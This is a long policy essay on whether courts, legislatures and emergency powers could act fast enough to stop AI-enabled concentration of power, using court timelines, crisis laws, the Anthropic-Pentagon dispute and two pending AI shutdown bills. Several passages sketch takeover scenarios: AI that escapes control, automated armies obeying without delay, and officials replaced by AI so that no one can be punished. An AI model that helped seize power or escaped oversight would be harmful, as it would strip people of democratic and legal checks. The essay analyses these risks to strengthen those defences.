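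State laws can bind a company that does business in the state, but states generally cannot regulate the federal government or its armed forces. States could therefore slow a chief executive who was concentrating power, but could do much less about a president doing the same. Congress could also take away the power states have. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, long enough to cover any of the three shorter takeoffs. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still act first with stricter laws.

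## How long courts take, and what they can stop in days

Courts can order a ministry or a company to stop within hours. They do not need to wait for an election or a new law because they apply laws that already exist. But they cannot open a case themselves, and they can act on one only if several conditions hold.

### What a court needs before it can act

A court can act only after somebody sues, and in American federal courts that person must have standing. This means the defendant has injured them, or is about to, in a way that a court order could remedy. A supplier that loses its government contracts has standing, but a citizen who fears that an AI company is becoming too powerful does not. Legislators can avoid this problem by authorising a public official to sue, as New York's RAISE Act does with the state's attorney general.

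Federal judges decide only concrete disputes. In 1793 the Supreme Court refused to answer legal questions from President Washington's cabinet, and federal courts have declined to give advisory opinions ever since. A plan to seize power therefore reaches a judge only once somebody has begun to carry it out or is clearly about to, unless prosecutors can already charge a crime such as conspiracy.

Before a judge will order the other side to hand over documents, plaintiffs must also state enough facts to make their claim plausible, which is difficult when the other side holds all the proof. The court must have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the subject and the parties, and Congress can narrow that authority for most federal courts. Finally, officials have to obey the court, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president.

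### Temporary orders and final judgments

Interim relief is the part of a court's work that can happen in days. It holds things in place until a final judgment decides who is right.

The quickest way for a court to stop something is a temporary restraining order. A judge can issue one within hours, sometimes before the other side has replied, and it normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction takes longer, because both sides get a hearing, but it can last until the case ends. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

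The losing side can then ask a higher court for emergency relief, and that court may suspend the order within a day based on short written arguments. Interim relief can therefore help the government as much as its opponents. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, judges have generally been able to protect only the people who sued, so everyone else needs a class action or their own suit.

### How long ordinary cases take

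The median federal civil case that reached trial in the year to June 2026 took 33.7 months to get there, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. In Washington, D.C., where people often sue the federal government, the median was 66.4 months. Filings nationwide rose by almost 19% that year, while the number of judgeships stayed at 677.

Most civil cases never reach trial, and the median civil case ended after 6.9 months. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* shows that only 1,462 of the 355,243 cases that closed in the year to September 2025, or about 0.4%, ended at trial. Leaving out the nearly 150,000 cases from a single Florida district raises the share only to 0.7%. Challenges to government decisions seldom need a trial, because the disputes are usually about the law or documents, so figures for time to trial overstate how long these challenges take.

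Appeals add to the wait. The median appeal reached a final order 9.9 months after the notice of appeal and 33.9 months after the case began in the lower court, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4*. Appeals against decisions of federal agencies, which often go straight to an appeals court, took 13.7 months, according to *Table B-4C*.

English courts reach trial sooner. Law Gazette reported a median of 55.9 weeks, about 13 months, for all but small claims in England and Wales between April and June 2026. The comparison is loose because the English figures cover many everyday disputes that American state courts would hear. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* gives a mean of 69.1 weeks for the same claims, which is higher than the median because some cases take far longer.

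### Four disputes with the executive

Courts can move far faster than these medians when judges treat a dispute as urgent. The *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, on 13 June 1971. The government sued two days later, and a judge temporarily barred further publication. The Supreme Court heard the case on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers on 30 June, 17 days after the first article.

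In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Three weeks later a district judge ruled the seizure illegal, but an appeals court suspended the judge's order the next day. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, and he returned the mills at once.

The courts took more than ten months to decide a challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs. Trump imposed the first of them on 1 February 2025 under a 1977 law on economic emergencies. A group of small businesses sued on 14 April, and the Court of International Trade ruled for them six weeks later, on 28 May. The next day an appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariffs while it appealed. The Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February 2026, nearly 13 months after the first order. By then importers had paid more than $130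 billion. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new global tariff under a different law.

Court challenges to detention at Guantanamo Bay took years. The first detainees arrived at the American naval base in Cuba on 11 January 2002, and relatives of several men sued the next month. The government argued that federal courts had no jurisdiction over foreigners held there. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in June 2004, but Congress passed laws in 2005 and 2006 to take the cases away from the courts. On 12 June 2008, six years and five months after the first arrivals, the Supreme Court held in *Boumediene v. Bush* that the detainees had a constitutional right to challenge their detention. Lakhdar Boumediene left Guantanamo in May 2009.

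How quickly courts acted depended partly on who needed a court order. The government needed one to keep the Pentagon Papers secret, so it could not simply go ahead while the case continued. In the other three disputes, the executive acted first and kept the mills, the money or the prisoners until a court stopped it. If a law requires officials to get a judge's approval beforehand, a slow court delays the officials. Such a law works badly if the judge hears only the government's side, as happened with the secret orders behind the NSA's phone programme.

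### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One 2026 court case concerns AI itself. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses". S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon also objected to a private company dictating how the military could use such tools in an emergency. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

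Hegseth relied on two laws and issued a separate notice under each on 4 March, according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic therefore had to fight in two courts, a trial court in San Francisco and the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit.

The San Francisco court acted first, when Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order. The injunction barred all the defendant agencies and their staff from carrying out the president's order, as PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026) describes, and suspended the label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that she put the injunction on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal.

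The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). This was not necessarily defiance, because the injunction had not yet taken effect and the label under the second law was not part of Lin's case.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The court took less than seven months, about half the median for appeals against agency decisions. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from its contractors' defence work, but other agencies could still use it.

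On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, nearly nine months after Trump's order, the full court had not ruled on the request. The case had taken this long even though the company had money, lawyers and an obvious injury, and both courts had moved quickly.

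### Rulings against the four takeoffs

The table measures disputes from the challenged act and ordinary cases from filing. The last column gives the shortest of the four reference takeoffs that lasts at least as long as the dispute or case.

| Ruling | Time taken | Fits within |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Hours to days | 4 months |
| Pentagon Papers, Supreme Court | 17 days | 4 months |
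| Anthropic, preliminary injunction | 27 days | 4 months |
| Steel seizure, Supreme Court | 55 days | 4 months |
| Anthropic, Lin's final ruling | 6 months | 1 year |
| Tariffs, Supreme Court | Nearly 13 months | 3 years |
| Median civil case that reaches trial | 33.7 months | 3 years |
| Median case decided on appeal, both courts | 33.9 months | 3 years |
| Trial and then appeal (sum of two medians) | About 44 months | 10 years |
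| Guantanamo, *Boumediene* | 77 months | 10 years |

Interim relief is therefore the only reliable court action in a four-month takeoff. Final rulings have sometimes been as fast, but only when the facts were already public and the Supreme Court cleared its calendar. Even in a political crisis, South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule on the country's impeached president in 2025. Under the invented figures used at the start, a one-year takeoff leaves a window of 14 months, so the tariff ruling would have arrived about a month before the window closed.

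These times don't include finding a plaintiff and evidence. A median case that ends on appeal takes 34 months, which in a three-year takeoff leaves two months for everything that must happen before filing.

An early order can make up for a late judgment, because it lengthens the conversion lag for as long as it holds. Judges can issue such an order most easily when the threat is a single visible act, such as a contract, a seizure of property or an order to dismiss staff. Officials' gradual dependence on AI advice is much harder to stop this way, because no single day's reliance does irreparable harm. Each order also usually covers only the act in dispute, so a president who loses under one law can try another, as Trump did with tariffs, and his opponents have to start again.

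### Where faster courts would not help

Secrecy can prevent a case from starting. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a law on foreign surveillance by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or would soon intercept, their communications. That June, Snowden's first leaked document showed that the NSA was collecting call records from part of the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show an injury, and it sued within a week. An appeals court found the phone programme unlawful in May 2015. The case took 23 months to reach that ruling, but secrecy had caused a much longer delay, because the programme had run for seven years before the leak. Somebody harmed by an AI system that a developer uses only internally would have the same difficulty showing an injury.

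When a case does get to court, judges often defer to security officials, asking whether a decision was reasonable rather than whether it was right. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority in the Anthropic case found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that the company might alter Claude to block military work. The two judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

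This reasoning affects more than one company's contracts. Forethought's researchers want AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, but under the majority's reading, building in such refusals can be enough to justify excluding a supplier from military work. The Pentagon also has a serious argument, since an army cannot safely depend on software that its maker may restrict during a war. But if a court settles the question by deferring to the Pentagon, the Pentagon gets to choose the safeguards that are meant to restrain it.

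Deference can also weaken procedures that legislators set up in advance. Anthropic complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to reply that the law provides. According to the company, the majority treated this as harmless because a reply would not have changed his decision.

The full D.C. Circuit may be less deferential to the executive. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, a Lawfare article, that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such a reversal would still come too late if an AI takeoff took a few months.

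Noncompliance can make even an immediate ruling useless. On the evening of 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg told government lawyers to turn back planes deporting Venezuelans under a 1798 law, in a lawsuit he had received that day. The planes went on to El Salvador, which imprisoned the men. The government argued that a spoken instruction did not bind it and that the planes had already left American airspace. Three weeks later the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders, ruling that the men should have sued in the districts where they were being held.

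Officials also sent Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador that day, although a judge had barred his removal there in 2019. They admitted this was a mistake. On 10 April, less than four weeks after his removal, the Supreme Court upheld an order that the government facilitate his return. He came back on 6 June, eight weeks after the ruling.

Most court orders take effect because the people who receive them comply. A judge can fine or jail an official who refuses, and even a president who wants to ignore a ruling needs staff willing to risk that. Replacing those staff with AI systems would remove most of the people a judge could punish.

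Courts can enforce orders more easily against a company than against a president. A judge can fine a company every day until it obeys and can freeze its accounts. Its bank, landlord and electricity supplier have no reason to break the law on its behalf. This advantage lasts only while the company needs those businesses and the officials who enforce judgments do not answer to its allies.

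## Crisis lawmaking and emergency powers

Institutions may act faster in an emergency than the pace of ordinary laws and lawsuits suggests. Legislatures that spend years on a routine bill have sometimes passed a major law in a day. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that Republicans and Democrats now cooperate mostly in crises. His examples are the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022, which followed the start of the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of January 2021. The first two took ten months or more after that attack, so other American laws are a better test of whether legislatures act quickly when alarmed.

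### Laws passed in a hurry

When Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, depositors had been withdrawing their money from banks for weeks. Two days later he closed every bank in the country, relying on a 1917 wartime law that may not have allowed it. Congress met on 9 March. The House debated the Emergency Banking Act for 40 minutes without printed copies. The Senate approved it 73 to 7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. The law endorsed what he had already done and gave him wide control over banking and gold. Treasury officials from the previous administration had drafted much of it.

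Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorised military force against those responsible, with one vote against out of 519. President Bush signed the resolution on 18 September. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Five days later Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks. The House rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, and American share prices fell by about 7% that day. The House approved a bailout on 3 October, and President George W. Bush signed it into law within hours, 18 days after the collapse.

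In 2020 Congress approved a larger sum even faster. Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March and signed the CARES Act, worth about $2 trillion, on 27 March. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0.

In all these cases, everyone could see the emergency, and legislators could see the harm each day of delay caused. The executive wanted the law and usually supplied the first draft. Congress gave the executive money or authority and took almost nothing away from it.

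Legislators did attach some limits. They refused Bush's request for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism, and they put expiry dates on many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers. Paulson's draft would have barred every court from reviewing his decisions, but Congress removed that provision and released the money in instalments. The CARES Act set up inspectors to watch the spending. Within two weeks Trump had sidelined the official the other inspectors had chosen to lead them.

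Congress has taken much longer to limit such powers afterwards. The table also includes the resolution that authorised force in Vietnam, which followed reports of attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin.

| Crisis | Law that gave power | Time after crisis | Law that later limited it | Time after crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964 | Authorisation of force | 6 days | War Powers Resolution | 9 years |
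| Attacks of September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days | USA FREEDOM Act | Nearly 14 years |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Bank rescue | 18 days | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months |

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress enacted over President Nixon's veto, restricts a president's use of troops without congressional approval. The Dodd-Frank Act mainly concerns banks, but it also cut the rescue fund to $475 billion and narrowed the Federal Reserve's power to make emergency loans.

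The famous cases also leave out the crises after which Congress failed to pass a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Congress passed the gun law on Solender's list almost ten years after Sandy Hook, and a month after another school massacre.

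So far, Congress has responded to the intrusions of July 2026 more as it did to Sandy Hook than to Lehman's collapse. On 29 July, 13 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the Senate Commerce Committee postponed its work on AI bills because members could not agree, according to *AI Legislative Status*, a survey by the law firm Buchanan. The bank rescue became law 18 days after Lehman collapsed.

Alarm shortens only the time a legislature takes to decide. If the legislature in the invented example decides in 18 days instead of 10 months, it still needs 2 months to notice the problem and 4 to enforce its decision, so its response takes about 6.6 months. That is well within the 14-month window of a one-year takeoff but slightly longer than the 6-month window of a four-month one. The faster decision also depends on an event that frightens legislators, and a group quietly concentrating power would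 try to avoid causing one.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's parliament did what none of those fast American laws did. It stopped an executive, and it took one night.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024. A military decree soon afterwards banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police closed the Assembly's gates, so some legislators climbed the fence. Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while staff barricaded the doors with furniture. At about 1 am the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 am, six hours after his announcement.

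Removing him took longer. A first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote. A second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, 122 days after the declaration. A four-month AI takeoff that began on the day of the declaration would have ended one day before his removal.

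The Assembly could act overnight because Yoon had announced martial law and the constitution already set out how to end it. Article 77 obliges a president to lift martial law when a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so nobody had to draft a law, wait for a signature or ask a court. Germany's Weimar constitution similarly let parliament revoke emergency decrees, but it also let the president dissolve parliament, which a South Korean president cannot do. When the Reichstag revoked a decree in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and the government soon reissued the decree.

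Legislators also had to get into the building. The motion needed 151 votes and would have failed if soldiers had kept out 40 more members. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he had not obeyed. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

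Two attempts to close Peru's Congress show how much the outcome depends on the armed forces. President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in April 1992 with the army's support and ruled until 2000. When President Pedro Castillo announced on television in December 2022 that he was closing Congress, the armed forces and police refused to back him, and Congress removed him from office about two hours later.

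A group that relied on AI could avoid most of what stopped Yoon. It would not need to announce itself, and an automated army would carry out orders without delay. No constitution has an article on officials who gradually hand their decisions to one company's software, so legislators would first have to agree on which rule the group had broken. South Korea is therefore good evidence that a legislature can defeat a conventional coup within hours, but much weaker evidence that it can defeat quieter methods.

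### How emergency powers should end

Constitutional scholars disagree about how much control a legislature should have during a crisis. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that a president should be able to act alone for only a week or two after a major terrorist attack. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators voted to extend it, and each extension would last only two or three months. The second extension would require 60% of the votes, the third 70%, and every later one 80%. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees.

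Ackerman's rising vote thresholds for extending an emergency would do little in the first weeks. The PATRIOT Act won 84% of the votes in the House and all but one in the Senate, enough to pass even the highest threshold. The thresholds would matter later, once fear has faded and a determined minority can end the emergency by withholding its votes.

American law instead puts the burden on an emergency's opponents. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. The declaration gives the president access to more than 120 special powers in other laws, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto that vote. In March 2019 the Senate voted 59 to 41 to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution and the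 House failed to override him, so the emergency continued with the support of only 41 senators, too few under Ackerman's rules.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think such controls do more harm than good. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that the important facts in an emergency are new and often secret, and that the executive has more of those facts and can change course faster than anyone else. Judges and legislators who second-guess it will usually be late or badly informed. Posner and Vermeule accept that presidents will sometimes be wrong, but expect deference to give better results on average. They later compared the responses of 2001 and 2008 and saw that both times Congress objected for a while, then gave the executive most of what it wanted because Congress had no alternative ready.

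*The Executive Unbound* (2011) argues that law restrains modern presidents only weakly, while politics restrains them strongly. A president who loses the public's trust loses elections, allies and the cooperation of officials. Political restraint may be enough in a war scare or a bank run. It is a poor defence against a seizure of power, because a group seizing power aims to stop needing votes or cooperation, and a president close to achieving that would have little reason to keep the public's trust.

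In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. If, for illustration, the chance of decline in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% in a year of emergency.

The study cannot prove that the emergencies caused the decline. The war or economic collapse behind an emergency may weaken a democracy, and leaders who already want to weaken it have a motive to declare an emergency. The second possibility is still a concern, because it would mean that people who want unchecked power find emergency powers useful for getting it.

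### The emergency orders in two AI bills

The American executive can already move quickly against an AI company. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic after the release of Claude Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the controls forced the company to withdraw public access to that model and another, Mythos 5. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

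Two pending bills would create a specific power to stop an AI system. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The text its sponsors published in June was the draft of the broader bill. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on 23 July. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the Kill Switch Act is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before the disclosure.

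The main terms appear in two U.S. House bills, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Condition | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Models used only inside the developer | Covered | Probably not covered |
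| Length of order | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | No limit |
| Earliest ordinary court review | After the second order, so up to 45 days | As soon as the company petitions |
| Role of Congress | Receives each order within 3 days | Receives a report, with no deadline |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use as soon as officials served the order. A new under secretary would advise on the order but could not block it. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional objections. After that, a federal court in Washington would review the order under a standard that favours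 the government, and it would be told to hurry but given no deadline for ruling. People who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Homeland Security Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before using the other power. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, but the bill's text requires the Secretary to find that an incident has happened. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill probably would not cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which began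 in a test of an unreleased model, because the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that outsiders can use.

Because Congress would have made the decision in advance, an order under either bill could take effect within hours. The weak point is detecting the danger. The FRONTIER Act would require outside auditors to report an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. The auditors might therefore not start work for 18 months, and a one-year takeoff could be over by then.

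Neither bill targets people who use AI to take power. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from help with weapons, from certain crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or from an AI that escapes control. The definition excludes lawful federal activity. The Kill Switch bill mostly concerns systems that do something their developer or operator did not intend. An AI that faithfully helped its owner manipulate a legislature would probably trigger neither bill's powers. A separate proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence comes closer to covering such uses. Its definition includes systems capable of "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios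 floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Who holds the powers matters as much as what triggers them. Both secretaries answer to the president, who could dismiss one who refused to act. This helps when the threat is a company, because a secretary backed by the whole government could halt a dangerous project within a day. But a president could also abuse these powers by having a secretary suspend an unfriendly developer and leave a friendly one alone. If AI were progressing at ten times today's pace, a 45-day suspension would set that developer back by 15 months of progress at the present rate before any court could rule on whether the evidence justified it.

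Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to misuse a shutdown power than to stop an emergency with it. Nobody can test that forecast yet, but the use of a similar power over electricity supports the worry. Since 2025 the Energy Department has used emergency orders to keep a Michigan coal plant available after its planned closing date, renewing each order before it expired. A federal appeals court struck down the first order on 11 September 2026, more than 15 months after the planned closing date, finding that there had been no emergency of the kind the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026) reports that the department issued another 90-day order in November without mentioning the ruling.

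The FRONTIER Act would restrain presidents in one way, by making its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. A president could still give a different reason, as the Pentagon did when it called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Congress could add an expiry date to the Kill Switch bill and require a vote for each renewal in the FRONTIER Act. Under the FRONTIER Act as drafted, a year-old order would be in its third renewal and would need only a new written finding from the Commerce Secretary. Under Ackerman's thresholds, it would need 80% of the votes. That would make it hard for a president to keep a rival company closed, but it would also allow 21 senators to let a company reopen while it was still dangerous. A simple majority vote every 90 days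 would be a more cautious compromise, since the president would have to keep winning support for the order, but a small group of the company's allies could not end it.

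## Why rapid technological change shifts authority to executives and security agencies

Both AI bills would give their emergency power to a cabinet secretary. Congress could have kept the decision for itself, as South Korea's parliament can with martial law, but its members could hardly judge overnight whether an AI model was about to cause a catastrophe. Legislators have faced the same choice over other fast-moving technologies and have often given the power to the executive.

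Handing over authority can help or hurt, depending on who is concentrating power. In the invented example, a legislature needs 16 months to respond, including 10 to decide. If a secretary with delegated power could decide in one month, the response to a company would take 7 months and fit easily within the 14-month window of a one-year takeoff. But if a president is concentrating power, the legislature still needs 16 months, and the president's extra powers might cut the conversion lag from 6 months to 3. The window would shrink to 11 months, and the legislature would act five months too late instead of two.

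### How authority moves

Authority often starts to shift when technology makes a statute outdated. In 1986 Congress let investigators read emails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days, because people then rarely left messages on a server that long. The rule came to cover most people's old mail as storage became cheap. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the bill died in the Senate.

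Legislators who foresee this problem write broad laws and leave the details to an agency. In 2018 Congress told the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" without listing any. Congress therefore doesn't have to amend the law for every new chip, but department officials now make the important decision of what to restrict.

Expertise and secret information then build up in the agencies. Officials who work on a subject every day know more about it than legislators who turn to it a few times a year, and access to classified information widens the gap. This has begun to happen in AI policy. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing* describes an executive order under which the NSA runs classified tests to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Members of Congress would have trouble checking a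 result they doubted, and the public could not check it at all.

Rivalry with other states gives officials a reason not to wait. An official who wants time for hearings has to explain what a rival might do in the meantime. Congress passed the 2018 export law as part of the annual defence bill, when many members worried about China acquiring American technology.

Temporary arrangements tend to last. Ending one usually takes a new law, which the president can veto, and by then an agency has staff, contractors and secrets tied to it. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of September 2001, and presidents have since used that authorisation against groups that did not exist at the time.

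### Theories of speed and secrecy

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman explains that classical liberal thinkers expected legislatures to deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, courts to apply those rules to past events, and executives to deal quickly with the present. This works as long as a rule made today still fits the cases of the next decade. When technology, society and everyday life all speed up, which Scheuerman calls social acceleration, statutes go out of date sooner and people turn to the executive, which they already think of as quick. He attributes the acceleration largely to competition between firms and between states. He regrets the result and looks for ways in which legislatures and citizens could still deliberate at higher speed.

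Scheuerman draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, whose politics he rejects. In the 1940s Schmitt wrote about a "motorized legislator", arguing that since 1914 European governments had sped up lawmaking by replacing debated statutes with decrees, and then decrees with even quicker administrative directives. Schmitt defended rule by presidential decree in the last years of the Weimar Republic, joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and the next year published a justification of killings that Hitler had ordered without trial. His description of faster lawmaking can be right despite his politics. Britain and the United States also delegated much lawmaking to the executive in those decades and remained democracies.

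Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, attributes the shift more to expertise and secrecy than to speed. His *National Security and Double Government* (2014) draws on the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, who thought that Britain's monarchy impressed the public while the cabinet governed. Glennon argues that Congress, the courts and even the president now play the monarchy's role in American security policy, while several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence and other security agencies make most of the decisions. He calls these officials the Trumanite network, after Harry Truman, who created much of the system, and uses them to explain why Barack Obama kept so many of George W. Bush's security policies.

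Jack Goldsmith, who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, gave a different explanation of the same continuity in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that courts, Congress, journalists and the government's own lawyers had forced changes to Bush's programmes by 2009, so Obama inherited corrected versions. If Goldsmith is right, the checks worked, but took most of a two-term presidency to do so.

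Speed also explains only part of the shift in authority, because executives are fast only at some things. A president can sign an order in a day, but agencies take about two and a half years to write a major rule. Rapid change therefore favours governing by order, and outsiders find it harder to take part in making an order than in writing a rule.

### The nuclear precedent

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war contracts, dropped his questions about one of the project's plants when the Secretary of War asked him to. He got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after becoming president.

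Congress took nearly a year after Hiroshima to decide who should control atomic weapons. The War Department's first proposal would have allowed serving officers to run the programme, and many atomic scientists campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to a commission of five civilians.

The same law made the government the owner of all material that could be used to make a bomb. It also made information about producing atomic weapons secret from the moment it existed, even if no official had ever seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The commission had to keep a joint committee of 18 members of Congress fully informed, which gave legislators a check, but few people outside the committee could tell whether it was using that check well.

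Civilian control kept the armed forces from owning the atomic bomb, but it also left the decision to use it with one person. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express approval. A 1948 policy paper confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. Congress had never voted to give presidents this sole authority.

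Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president mainly to restrain his generals, at a time when bombers took hours to reach their targets. Missiles later made speed a reason too. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, so a president has only minutes to decide on a response and does not need anyone else's agreement. Fear of a surprise attack also led Dwight Eisenhower, in the late 1950s, to authorise some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

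Presidents have kept the authority to launch nuclear weapons without Congress even for a first strike, when there would usually be time for a vote. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in 2016 that would require Congress to declare war before a first strike. They have reintroduced it several times, and it has never passed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

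The United States government owned the bomb, the uranium and the secrets, but private companies build frontier AI.

| | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Government, through contractors | Private companies |
| Owner of the essential inputs | Government, by law | Mostly companies |
| Secrecy | Set by law | Mostly commercial, with some classified testing |
| Use outside government | None | Very widespread |
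| Main overseer in Congress | One joint committee | Several competing committees |

In 1946 no company could refuse to let the armed forces have the atomic bomb on the military's terms. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's terms for using its AI, and lost the Pentagon's business as a result. The Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills would also make it hard for a president to take over an AI company without a law from Congress.

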